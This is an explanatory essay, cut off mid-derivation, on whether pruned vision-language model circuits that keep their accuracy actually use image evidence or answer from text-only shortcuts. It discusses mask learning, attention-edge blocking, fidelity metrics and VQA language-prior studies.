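# Preserved accuracy in pruned vision-language models that can answer without the image

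## How a vision-language model is pruned and what an answer can rest on

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text and produces text. Pruning means removing parts of such a model after training. Engineers prune a model so that it takes less computation to run. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a network computes its outputs, prune to isolate a circuit, which is a part of the model that they claim is enough for a given task. A circuit that still answers questions about images correctly does not prove that its connections carry information from the image to the answer. For example, a model asked "What colour is the banana?" about a photograph can often be right by answering "yellow" without using the photograph, because most bananas are yellow and a model can learn that from text.

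### From the photograph to the answer

*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual layout, in which a vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a projector maps them into the space where the language model represents words, and the language model processes them together with the text. Each projected vector, called an image token, takes up one position in the input sequence, as a word or word fragment does. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, cuts an 896 × 896 pixel image into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, pools the resulting 4,096 vectors down to 256, and sends those through a linear projection into the language model. The banana might cover a few dozen of the 256 image tokens, which are followed by a handful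 of text tokens from the question.

Inside the language model, every position $i$ carries a vector called its hidden state. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as two additions to it:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

The term $f$ comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. The term $a$ comes from attention, the only operation that passes information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. In a head, a position compares its "query" vector with the "key" vectors of the positions it can read, and takes in a weighted sum of their "value" vectors. An attention edge is the connection through which one position reads another. At the last position, the answer position, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability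 for every word in its vocabulary, and "yellow" gets the highest probability.

Information about the colour of the photographed banana therefore has to travel from image tokens to the answer position along attention edges. These edges, which run from image tokens to text tokens and on to the answer, form the cross-modal pathway. To trace it in the LLaVA family of models, Zhang and colleagues blocked edges in windows of nine layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. In LLaVA-1.5-13b, blocking the edges from image tokens to question tokens in the lowest layers cut that probability by about 60% on average across six kinds of question. Blocking the direct edges from image tokens to the answer position had very little effect. The information mainly passes from the image to the question tokens, and from there to the answer position.

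The newer model described in Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) uses DeepStack, which adds image features to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers as well as to the input. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) gave the input entry and the deeper entries different versions of one photograph, with a single object recoloured in one of them. In the original DeepStack model, recolouring the object for the deeper entries alone changed 63% of answers about it, against 5% for the input entry alone. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, the input entry decided 65–74% of answers and the deeper entries none. When every entry receives the same image, as in ordinary testing, we cannot tell from a correct answer which entry decided it. Attention edges also describe some models less well than others. According to *ReLoop-UME*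 (2026), 18 of the 24 layers in Qwen3.5-2B use linear attention. Such layers can fold earlier positions into a running summary, so it is less clear what cutting one edge between two positions would mean there.

### Three attention paths

In the usual prompt the image comes before the question, and each position can read only itself and what precedes it. Image tokens therefore cannot read the question. *MWOP* (2026), a paper on pruning for speed, expresses this as a block matrix of attention weights, in which rows stand for the positions that read and columns for the positions they read:

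$$A = \begin{bmatrix} A_{VV} & 0 \\ A_{TV} & A_{TT} \end{bmatrix}$$

$V$ stands for visual and $T$ for text. The three blocks that remain are the image-to-image, image-to-text and text-to-text paths. (The paper labels the middle one "T2V", putting the reader first; the information moves from image to text.)

Removing the image-to-image path stops image tokens from exchanging information inside the language model, which matters if the answer depends on how distant regions relate. The model can still use the image, because the vision encoder has already mixed information across patches and text tokens can still attend to every image token. When *MWOP* masked this path in LLaVA-OneVision-7B without retraining, performance on grounding tasks, which require locating things in an image, fell sharply once the masked share passed 40%. General question answering held up under much more masking, and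 a question about the colour of a banana probably depends little on this path.

Removing the image-to-text path keeps image information from reaching the answer, provided the cut covers every layer and every text position, including the answer position. If only the edges from the image to the answer position are blocked, the colour can still reach the answer through the question tokens. In the same experiments, grounding performance stayed above 90% of its starting level even with 70% of the path masked. After a complete cut, the model can still read the question and produce an answer.

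Text-to-text edges carry the words of the question to the answer position, along with whatever the question tokens have collected from the image. When these edges were cut, accuracy collapsed at around 70–80% masking, but the collapse alone does not show whether the model was missing the question's words or the image information.

### What researchers remove and what they put in its place

Pruning can remove whole image tokens from the sequence, attention heads, edges, single neurons in the feed-forward networks, or individual weights. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a weight-pruning method called Wanda, which scores each weight by its size multiplied by the norm of the input it receives, $|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert x_j \rVert$, and deletes the weights with the lowest scores. Deleting half the weights in LLaVA's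 vision encoder and projector lowered accuracy on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, from 54.1% to 47.5%. Pruning therefore does not always preserve accuracy, and the cases where it does need an explanation.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses "edge" to mean a connection between two components, such as an attention head in one layer and a feed-forward network in a later one. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) prunes connections of this kind. Unless the researcher also specifies token positions, an edge covers both image and text positions, so the fact that it survives pruning doesn't show which positions the model needs it for.

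When a component is ablated, its output has to be replaced with something. Zero is the simplest choice, but as Miller and colleagues point out, it can push the network far from the activations it normally produces. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many inputs. Resampling substitutes its activation from a run on another input, for example the same question with a different photograph. Both methods remove only what varies across the inputs and leave whatever is constant. In the banana example, if a researcher computes the averages over photographs of bananas, nearly all of them yellow, the average activation can itself carry "yellow", and the replacement then supplies the circuit with the colour information that the ablation was meant to remove.

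Whether a circuit appears to work can depend on what replaces the removed activations. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) built circuits in text-only language models using activations from a corrupted prompt as the replacement. When it used mean activations instead, the circuit for a code documentation task scored 0.00 in Llama-3.2-3B but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. Attention edges raise a similar issue. Zhang and colleagues block an edge before the model normalises its attention weights, so the weights of the remaining edges increase to make up the missing share. *MWOP* zeroes the edge's contribution after normalisation, which leaves the other edges unchanged.

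Removing a position's updates leaves its hidden state in place, and later positions can still form keys and values from that state and read them. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Decision Circuits of Multimodal Large Language Models*, learned separately for image, question and answer positions which updates to keep, and replaced the rest with fixed means. In the circuits extracted from Qwen3-VL-2B for GQA and for POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present, no attention update survives at any image position, and feed-forward updates survive there in only two layers. A map of the surviving updates would make these circuits look almost blind, but their question tokens still read the image tokens.

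### Accuracy, fidelity and dependence on the image

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the labels. Fidelity is how closely a circuit's outputs match those of the full model, whether or not those outputs are correct. Dependence on the image is how far the output changes when the image does. A pruned model can score high on any one of these and low on another.

Shijo and colleagues measure fidelity with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's distribution over the answer options, $p_f$, and the circuit's, $p_m$, averaged over test questions:

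$$\mathrm{KL}(p_f \,\|\, p_m) = \sum_{a} p_f(a) \ln \frac{p_f(a)}{p_m(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the full model gives "yellow" 0.9 and "green" 0.1, and the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both answer "yellow", so accuracy is unchanged, but the divergence is about 0.23. Now suppose the full model gives them 0.51 and 0.49, and the circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The answer changes, but the divergence is below 0.001.

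In real circuits, too, divergence is only loosely related to the change in accuracy. The circuit that Shijo and colleagues extracted from Gemma-3-4B on GQA had a divergence of 0.289 and scored 0.2 points higher than the full model, although the two gave the same answer on only 88.2% of questions. A circuit from Qwen3-VL-2B on MME, a broad set of yes/no questions, had a slightly smaller divergence of 0.254 but lost 5.3 points. The change in accuracy is the share of answers the circuit corrects minus the share it makes wrong, so a circuit can change many answers with little effect on accuracy.

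Usage in the literature blurs the distinction. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) counts a circuit as faithful if its accuracy stays within a small tolerance of the full model's. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead defines faithfulness as a ratio,

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is an average score on the output, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component at its mean. Subtracting the baseline denies the circuit credit for anything the means supply by themselves. But the baseline switches off the processing of text along with the processing of the image, so a circuit that gets "yellow" from the word "banana" keeps full credit for it.

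A circuit can match the full model perfectly when neither uses the image, so fidelity doesn't show whether an answer depends on it. If only the full model uses the image, the two can still agree closely when the image matches the usual answer, as with a photograph of yellow bananas. Shijo and colleagues therefore also report the divergence between the two after replacing the image and keeping the question and options fixed. For their Qwen3-VL-8B circuit on GQA, the divergence rose from 0.212 to 0.354 after the swap. This is a harder test of fidelity, but two models that both answer without using the image would still pass it.

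### The right colour without the picture

The banana example dates back to *VQA* (2015), which introduced a large dataset of free-form questions about images and used the example to explain why models given only the question did surprisingly well. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) described the extreme case, a model that always answers "yellow" when asked a banana's colour because its training data contain too few bananas of any other colour. A model's language prior is the answer it favours from the question and general knowledge, before it processes the image. A text-only shortcut is any cue in the question, the options or the dataset that gives the right answer without the image. The prior is one such cue, and a list of options with only one plausible colour is another. A blind baseline measures how often such cues are enough by withholding the image.

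The wording of a question can determine whether the correct answer depends on the image or on prior knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) asks a model what colour an object is "here" and what colour it is "usually", using images such as a blue strawberry. The images come from the dataset of *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), which recoloured everyday objects to contradict expectation. For an ordinary red strawberry or yellow banana, both questions have the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the image.

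If a researcher prunes a model on photographs of yellow bananas and the model still answers correctly, at least three kinds of circuit could explain the result.

| Circuit | Image-to-text edges kept | Answer to a yellow banana | Answer to a green banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed route | none | yellow | yellow |
| Idle route | some | yellow | yellow |
| Working route | some | yellow | green |

Inspecting the surviving edges reveals a closed route but does not distinguish an idle route from a working one, since the two can have exactly the same edges. Idle edges may survive because the pruning procedure reached its tolerance and stopped before getting to them, or because later layers need a typical vector from the image positions, regardless of which photograph it comes from.

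A pruned model may also keep a route from image to answer that works only in part. When the question is "What colour is the fruit?", the retained edges may carry the object's identity, a banana, while the language prior supplies the colour. The answer would then change if the photograph showed cherries instead, but not if it showed a green banana. This circuit uses the image, but the visual evidence that would settle the colour never gets through. We therefore need to establish when preserved accuracy shows that a retained cross-modal pathway carries visual evidence for the answer, which is a more specific question than whether the pruned model is right or uses the image at all.

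## The case that a pruned model shows the pathways the full model uses

If a researcher prunes most of a vision-language model and the remaining circuit still says the bananas in a photograph are yellow, the circuit must have reached that answer through the connections it still has. If the only edges out of the image tokens lead to the question tokens, it follows from the wiring alone that any image information in the answer came through the question tokens, provided the values that replace the pruned edges carry no information about that particular photograph.

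It is harder to show that the full model uses the same circuit. Pruning with frozen weights leaves each surviving attention head with the function it learned in training. Circuits of the same size built from randomly chosen parts fail, so the choice of parts matters. When researchers repeat the search from another starting point, or in another model, much of the structure recurs. We should expect this if the circuit is part of the full model's mechanism, but there would be little reason for it if pruning had created a new way of answering. On this view, a small structure that is sufficient and keeps recurring is a good candidate for how the full model works, though this isn't proof.

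### Learning a mask

A model with 1,000 removable parts has $2^{1000}$ possible circuits, so nobody can try them all. Mask learning turns the choice into something gradient descent can handle. The researcher freezes the model's weights and gives each part $i$ a gate $m_i$ between 0 and 1. The part's output becomes

$$\tilde{h}_i = m_i h_i + (1 - m_i)\, r_i$$

where $h_i$ is the normal output and $r_i$ is the replacement, such as a mean. An open gate ($m_i = 1$) leaves the part alone and a closed one ($m_i = 0$) swaps in the replacement. In between, the model's answers change smoothly with the gate, so the training procedure can adjust all the gates together.

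A gate that settles at 0.03 would still leak information. The usual remedy is to draw each gate at random during training, from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or exactly 1. In the version that Shijo and colleagues use, each gate has one learnable number, $\log \alpha$, and every draw starts from a random $u$ between 0 and 1:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log \alpha}{2/3}\right), \qquad m = \min(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1))$$

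Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The second formula stretches that range slightly at both ends, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With $\log \alpha = 0$, the gate is exactly 0 in about 17% of draws and exactly 1 in another 17%. The probability that the gate is above 0 is roughly $\sigma(\log \alpha + 1.6)$. Because this probability is smooth, training can penalise its average over the gates, which gives the expected size of the circuit. At the end, gates with a probability above one half become 1 and the rest become 0.

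The size penalty alone would close every gate, so a second term has to hold the circuit to the full model's behaviour. Shijo and colleagues state the problem as a constraint:

$$\min_{m}\; S(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_f \,\|\, p_m)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

$S$ is a weighted average of the fractions of heads, feed-forward blocks and neurons that remain, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest mean divergence from the full model that the researcher will accept. A fixed penalty weight needs tuning for each case. On one model, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a weight of 30 gave an acceptable circuit with 17.1% of the computation. A weight of 10 left 30.2%, and a weight of 100 pushed the divergence above $\varepsilon$. Shijo and colleagues therefore adjust the weight during training. Every 200 updates, they round the gates and measure the resulting circuit's divergence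 on validation questions. Once training is under way, the weight falls from about 50 at a divergence of 0.15 to 5 at 0.24, 1 at 0.248 and 0.5 at 0.275. They pick the smallest saved circuit that met the tolerance.

The constraint compares the circuit's output distribution with the full model's and doesn't use the labels, so any preserved accuracy isn't the result of fitting the mask to the correct answers. Some other methods add a term for the correct answer, so this defence doesn't apply to them.

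### What text-only models contributed

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues, introduced this edge-level method of finding circuits. They put a gate on every edge, which is a connection between two components. A removed edge carries the activation from a corrupted prompt, a slightly altered version of the original with a different correct answer. Their largest test used CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code, on expressions such as "not True and False". They kept 1,041 of 3,872,820 edges, and accuracy fell from 82% to 79.25%. When the prompt included worked examples, a separate search kept 1,464 edges, and accuracy fell from 89.25% to 87.25%. The two circuits shared 653 edges, over 1,700 times the number expected by chance.

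Better evidence comes from models whose mechanism is known in advance. A tool called Tracr produces such models by compiling a written program into the weights of a small transformer. Edge Pruning recovered the correct circuit perfectly for both programs that Bhaskar and colleagues tried, one that computes the proportion of x's so far and one that reverses a list. These networks have only two and three layers and are far simpler than a vision-language model, but they show that learned masks can find the true mechanism when there is a single clean one.

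GPT-2 Small has no complete known circuit to check against, so Bhaskar and colleagues removed the edges in a circuit one at a time, first from the circuit and then from the full model. Every edge that mattered to the full model also mattered to the circuit. But some edges made a small difference to the circuit and none to the full model, perhaps because the full model has backup parts that pruning had removed. Bhaskar and colleagues advise verifying anything learned from a circuit on the full model, and warn that a circuit can match the full model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the full model produces them.

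Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, pruned attention edges between individual token positions. They gave each edge an on-off gate and continued training the model to use as few edges as possible while keeping its next-word prediction loss close to the original. This left 0.22% of attention edges active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B. Circuits for particular tasks also shrank. On a letter-copying task, accounting for 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer took 61 attention heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one.

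So a capable language model can run on very few attention edges. This is weaker evidence about the original model's pathways than Edge Pruning provides, because the extra training changed the weights. The surviving edges are the routes the retrained model uses, and the original may have spread the same work over many more. Both studies also used only text, so they support the general method but did not test it on image information.

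The argument is much weaker for pruning without a learned mask. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, tested FLAP, a compression method that ranks attention heads by their weights and activation statistics. They compared it with path patching, which replaces activations along one path at a time and measures the effect on the answer. At equal performance on GPT-2 Small, the path-patching circuits were at least 47% smaller than FLAP's. FLAP tended to discard heads that respond only to particular inputs, which are often the heads that perform the task. It did even worse in a vision-language model. When Shijo and colleagues ran FLAP on Qwen3-VL-2B and kept about 60% of the weights, accuracy on GQA fell from 85.4% to 36.4%.

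### Circuits in vision-language models

Shijo and colleagues applied mask learning to questions about images in November 2026. The model receives an image, a question and a list of lettered options, and its answer is the letter with the highest probability at the last position. They sort the positions in this prompt into six roles: a fixed header, the image tokens, a token that marks the end of the image, the question with its options, a fixed instruction, and the answer position. Most gates are specific to a role, and the roles share only the choice of neurons inside the feed-forward networks.

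The means that replace skipped updates come from 30 training images, with separate means for each role. Because they are fixed in advance, the circuit runs without a second pass through the full model to compute replacements. For most tasks, the masks were trained on about 3,000 questions, and the training signal also included the full model's answers after the image was changed.

The study covers five models: Qwen3-VL in its 2B, 4B and 8B sizes, Gemma-3-4B and InternVL3-8B. Besides GQA, POPE and MME, it uses AI2D, a set of four-option questions about diagrams. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the circuits kept 4.1% to 42.2% of the language model's computation. The table gives the range across the five models for each benchmark.

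| Benchmark | Computation kept | Same answer as full model | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 4.1–13.6% | 92.4–94.2% | −0.8 to +0.6 |
| GQA | 13.9–26.8% | 86.9–89.8% | −3.5 to +0.2 |
| MME | 17.7–34.6% | 83.6–89.8% | −5.3 to +0.2 |
| AI2D | 32.8–42.2% | 83.2–89.2% | −4.0 to +0.2 |

Computation here means the arithmetic in the language model's matrix multiplications when it answers 16 questions about each image. It excludes the vision encoder, which is not pruned. With the stricter tolerance of 0.15, the circuits were larger, using 6.4–71.2% of the full model's computation. Their accuracy stayed within about a point of the full model's in 16 of the 20 model and benchmark combinations.

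Shijo and colleagues compared the learned circuit with random circuits that had the same number of heads and feed-forward blocks in each layer and role. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the random circuits scored 36.5% on GQA, while the learned circuit scored 83.6%. On POPE, which has two options per question, the random circuits scored 50.0%, no better than guessing, while the learned circuit scored 89.0%. The learned circuit's accuracy therefore depends on which heads it contains, not just on how many it has in each layer and role.

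Repeating the extraction with three random seeds changed the circuits' size and divergence very little. Shijo and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of parts they share by the number that appear in either. For heads at particular roles, this overlap averaged between 0.48 and 0.84, depending on model and benchmark. For Qwen3-VL-2B on GQA it was 0.80, while random circuits of the same size would overlap by 0.45. For Gemma-3-4B on AI2D it was 0.83, but random circuits would overlap by 0.77, because circuits that keep most of the heads inevitably share many of them. Individual neurons recurred much less, with an overlap as low as 0.18 for InternVL3-8B on POPE. Claims about which layers and roles matter therefore have better support than claims about particular neurons.

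### The route that keeps coming back

The most stable feature of these circuits is the depth of the heads in each role. The average position of heads at the question tokens is 22–37% of the way through the layers, compared with 56–81% for heads at the answer position. Question heads came before answer heads in all 60 circuits from the three seeds. In 18 of the 20 circuits from the main run, the instruction tokens and the end-of-image token kept no updates.

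These figures show where heads run, but not what they read. To find out what they read, Shijo and colleagues froze each circuit and learned a second set of gates, one for each pair of token roles in each layer. Each gate controls whether tokens in one role may attend to tokens in the other. For Qwen3-VL-2B on GQA, 54 of 104 such reads remained. Question tokens read the image in 12 of the first 15 layers, and the answer position read the question tokens in later layers. The answer position never read the image directly. Direct reads of the image were also absent from the answer position in 16 of the 20 circuits overall, and in the other four they remained in only one to three layers.

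Pathways among the image tokens are less regular. On AI2D, the Qwen3-VL-2B circuit kept heads at image positions in the middle layers and let image tokens attend to each other in layers 5 to 12. Shijo and colleagues suggest that this may combine the elements of a diagram. Gemma-3-4B kept heads at image positions on every benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues had found the same path from image to question to answer two years earlier by blocking edges in unpruned LLaVA models. They used about 5,500 GQA questions, nearly all of which the models answered correctly. In LLaVA-1.5-13b, blocking the edges from image to question caused the sharp drop in the lowest layers and a second drop around layer 10 of 40, which averaged about 21% for four of the six kinds of question. To see what each stage transfers, they separated the image patches containing the objects relevant to the question from the rest of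 the picture. The first drop came mostly from the rest of the picture and the second mostly from the object patches. The question tokens seem to receive general information about the scene first and the relevant details afterwards. Blocking the edges from question to answer position was damaging in the middle layers, and the correct word became probable at the answer position at about the same depth.

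Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), blocking the direct edges from the image to the answer position in all layers had almost no effect, while blocking the edges from image to text did the most harm. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports the same pattern for video and sound in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. Blocking the edges from video and sound to the question tokens in the middle layers caused large drops, while blocking their edges to the answer position changed almost nothing.

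### Why agreement between the two methods counts

A well-known weakness of mask learning is that choosing which parts of a network to keep can amount to training it, as Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*. Earlier research on the "strong lottery ticket hypothesis" found that large networks with random weights contain subnetworks that already perform a task. A search over masks could likewise assemble a new solution from existing parts. Haider and colleagues think this is more likely when removed parts are replaced with zeros or means, because the circuit then runs on unusual activations and may learn to compensate for them. They prefer to use activations from a corrupted prompt, which push towards a wrong answer, so that the circuit has to contain the parts that distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. Shijo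 and colleagues use means, so the objection applies to their method.

Blocking edges in the full model involves no learning, so no search can assemble a new route, and everything outside the blocked edges stays in place. But if the model has a backup for those edges, blocking them may do no harm even though the model normally uses them. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* faces this problem with some cuts that caused much smaller drops. The paper allows that the information may have passed through special tokens that remained open, or that the model may have rerouted it along the direct path.

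Blocking can miss a route that the model uses, and mask learning can find one that it doesn't. When both methods find the same route, neither weakness easily explains the result. The two studies also used different models, different replacements for what they removed and different measures of damage. Blocking shows that the full LLaVA models depend on the path through the question tokens, and the pruned circuits show that five other models need little beyond this path to produce their answers. Both methods indicate that the models can do without the direct path, but the models may still use it a little when it is available.

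The two methods would have agreed in some respects anyway. If image information goes through the question tokens at all, they have to collect it before they can pass it on. It almost follows from the architecture that the first step comes in earlier layers than the second, so it would be odd to count this order as two separate discoveries. The agreement that counts as evidence is about the direct path from image to answer position. The models could have used that path, but two very different methods both showed that it was dispensable.

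The route may also depend on how a model learned to handle images. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) compared models like LLaVA, which are built on an already trained language model, with models trained from scratch to produce both text and images. In the models trained from scratch, image information reached the text through a narrow gate localised to single tokens, whereas in the LLaVA type many image tokens carried it. A circuit found in one type of model is therefore poor evidence about the other.

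### What Shijo and colleagues do not claim

Shijo and colleagues do not claim that their circuits are unique or the smallest possible. They add that the interpretation of a circuit depends on how one divides the tokens into roles, the use of means as replacements, and the distribution of questions. Several of these limits are visible in their results.

The size of the circuit depends partly on how many training questions the search uses. For Qwen3-VL-2B on GQA, the circuit kept 21.7% of the computation with 300 questions and 13.4% with 10,000, at nearly the same divergence from the full model. A head in the larger circuit may remain only because the search had too little data to remove it. The circuit's size also depends on whether heads can be selected separately for each role. When Qwen3-VL-8B had to use the same heads at every position, the circuit needed 27.8% of the computation to match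 the fidelity that role-specific gates reached with 16.9%.

Uniqueness matters more for the claim about pathways, because several different circuits can fit one model, and a sufficient circuit may leave out much that the full model relies on. Shijo and colleagues measured the importance of each head in the full Qwen3-VL-2B by replacing its output with its output from a run on another image. On GQA, importance was spread widely over the network. When they built a circuit by adding the most important parts first, it needed 53.6% of the computation to meet the tolerance, while the learned mask needed 15.8%. This can be read as a success for mask learning, which finds a compact combination by accounting for how parts work together. The result also suggests that the full model spreads its work over many heads that the compact circuit leaves out. In that case, the circuit shows one route in the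 full model, which may use others alongside it.

Finally, a circuit describes how a model handles the questions used to extract it. The circuit that Shijo and colleagues extracted from Qwen3-VL-8B on AI2D lost only 0.4 points on POPE, but the POPE circuit lost 57.8 points on AI2D, which left it near chance for four options. POPE asks only whether an object is present, so the extraction could remove anything those questions didn't require. If every question could be answered without the image, such as what color a banana is, the extraction could also remove the path from the image.

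## The case that kept accuracy may show only that the text was enough

If a benchmark's questions don't require the image, a researcher may prune a model, find its accuracy intact, and still not know whether the surviving edges bring any evidence from the image to the answer. In steps, the objection is:

1. A pruned model answers a set of questions about as accurately as the full model.
2. For nearly all the questions that the full model gets right, the wording, the answer options or regularities in the dataset are enough to give the right answer.
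3. The pruned model still has the text-to-text edges it needs to use those cues.
4. Neither the pruning procedure nor the accuracy score penalises a circuit for answering from the text.
5. The pruned model would therefore have kept about the same accuracy whether or not its surviving image-to-text edges carried evidence for the answer.
6. So its accuracy does not show that those edges carry such evidence.

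The argument leaves open whether the pruned model uses the image. The edges may carry the colour of the banana, but the accuracy score would be the same if they didn't.

The argument is stronger for some studies than for others. If the text is enough for only half of the questions that the full model gets right, a circuit that ignores the image will get many of the others wrong, and its accuracy will fall noticeably. Some procedures also penalise answering from the text alone, at least indirectly. Shijo and colleagues do this by including changed images in training.

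### Lessons from 2015 to 2020

Evidence that text alone is often enough to answer questions about images predates today's vision-language models. *VQA* asked the people writing its questions to stump an imaginary "smart robot", and to write only questions that require the image. The researchers trained one network on the questions alone and another on the questions and image features. They also asked people to answer with and without the image. The table gives percent accuracy on free-form answers, where an answer gets full marks if at least three of ten people gave it.

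| | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.7 | 70.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Network, question only | 50.4 | 78.4 | 34.7 | 30.0 |
| Network, question and image | 57.8 | 80.5 | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| People, question only | 40.8 | 67.6 | 25.8 | 21.2 |
| People, question and image | 83.3 | 95.8 | 83.4 | 72.7 |

The question-only network reached 87% of the accuracy of the network that also had the image. On yes/no questions, the image added only about two percentage points. For questions beginning "Is there", accuracy was 86.5% without the image and 86.4% with it, and for "How many" questions it was higher without the image (43.8%) than with it (40.3%). If pruning had removed such a model's ability to use the image, its overall accuracy would have barely revealed the loss, and its accuracy on some types of question would not have revealed it at all.

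The question-only network also scored almost ten points higher than people who had only the question. It can't have had more general knowledge than they did, but it had learned patterns in the dataset's answers. For example, 59% of yes/no answers were "yes", and 26% of answers to number questions were "2". Some shortcuts are visible only in the statistics of the whole dataset, so a researcher can't rule out a text-only shortcut by reading the questions and judging that they need the image.

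These habits help only when the test questions follow the same patterns. Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged the data so that they didn't. They grouped the questions by type (the first few words) and correct answer, then divided the groups so that no combination of type and answer appeared in both the training set and the test set. In the first version of the rearranged dataset, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), the most common answer to "What sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing. All the existing models they tested did significantly worse than on the original split. The second version, VQA-CP v2, is large enough to rule out a fluke of sampling. It has 245,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions, according to *MUTANT* (2020).

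Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!*, report that UpDn, a standard model of the time, scored 64.4% on held-out questions from VQA v2, which pairs images to weaken these habits, but only 40.1% on the VQA-CP v2 test set. Its accuracy on the training questions was almost the same, at 83.4% and 84.0%. On VQA-CP the learned habits favour wrong answers, so even a model that combines them with real visual evidence loses accuracy. The 24-point fall therefore doesn't mean that UpDn had answered 24% of the questions without the image. The VQA v2 test didn't reveal this reliance on habits because its answers followed the same pattern as the training answers. Pruning studies usually extract and test a circuit on questions from one benchmark, so their tests can miss it too.

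The same paper contains the closest precedent for inferring from a score how a model uses the image. Two training methods, HINT and SCR, were meant to improve grounding, which here means basing the answer on the relevant part of the image. They used human cues about which image regions matter to train the model to be more sensitive to those regions. Their published scores on VQA-CP v2 were 46.7% and 49.5%, well above UpDn's 40.1%, and the natural explanation was that the models now relied on the right regions.

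To test this explanation, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan replaced the human cues with irrelevant ones, and then with random importance scores between 0 and 1. Accuracy still improved, even when they drew new random scores in every pass through the training data, so that the model never had a consistent set of regions to look at. Better grounding therefore could not explain the gain. On ordinary VQA v2 questions, the published scores of both methods were one to two points below UpDn's. This would make sense if the methods mainly weakened the model's reliance on common answers, which helps on VQA v2 and hurts on VQA-CP. When accuracy is preserved after pruning, researchers need a similar control, in which they disrupt the supposed visual mechanism and check whether the score changes.

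### Text can still outweigh the image

Current models read images far better than earlier ones, but their text-based expectations can still determine an answer. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a missing word in a caption, first from the text alone and then with the photograph. In one example, the caption is "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the photograph shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. A model may write "volleyball" because people usually play volleyball on a beach.

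They measure the strength of the expectation by comparing two probabilities that the model gives when it has only the text $x$:

$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat{w} \mid x)}{P(\hat{w} \mid x) + P(w^{*} \mid x)}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the word the model chooses from the text and $w^{*}$ is the correct word. If the photograph shows green bananas and the model, given only the text, assigns a probability of 0.8 to "yellow" and 0.1 to "green", the score is 0.89. Across 2,839 captions, all five models tested made fewer correct completions when the score was higher, even though they were also given the photograph.

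Fang and colleagues also looked at captions where the text alone had produced a wrong word. When Gemma 3 4B kept its wrong word after receiving the photograph, it still correctly answered 92.9% of questions such as "Is soccer being played in the image?" The right answer to all those questions was "yes". When the right answer was "no", as in "Are the women playing volleyball?", the model was correct only 16.1% of the time. The high score could mean that the model had the visual information and did not use it for the caption, but it may simply reflect a tendency to say "yes". The link between strong expectations and wrong completions is the safer finding because it doesn't depend on these questions.

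A model that answers from a strong learned association, such as bananas being yellow, is wrong only when the photograph contradicts it. Most photographs of bananas show yellow ones, so on an ordinary benchmark, a model can get much of its accuracy from such associations even if they override the image. A circuit that keeps only these associations can retain that part of the accuracy.

### The smallest divergence without the image

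A model may contain a text-only shortcut that doesn't survive pruning. Extraction methods such as that of Shijo and colleagues look for the smallest circuit whose mean divergence from the full model stays below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, so we can study when pruning would favour a shortcut by asking how closely a predictor without the image can copy the full model.

Let $p_f(a \mid q, v)$ be the probability that the full model gives to answer $a$ for question $q$ and image $v$, and let $r(a \mid q)$ be any predictor that has only the question. Now average the full model's probabilities over all the images that might come with the question:

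$$\bar{p}(a \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_{V \mid q}\left[p_f(a \mid q, V)\right]$$

For any answer, $\ln (p_f / r)$ equals $\ln (p_f / \bar{p}) + \ln (\bar{p} / r)$. The last logarithm does not involve the image, so averaging over images replaces its weights $p_f$ with $\bar{p}$. The mean divergence therefore splits into two parts:

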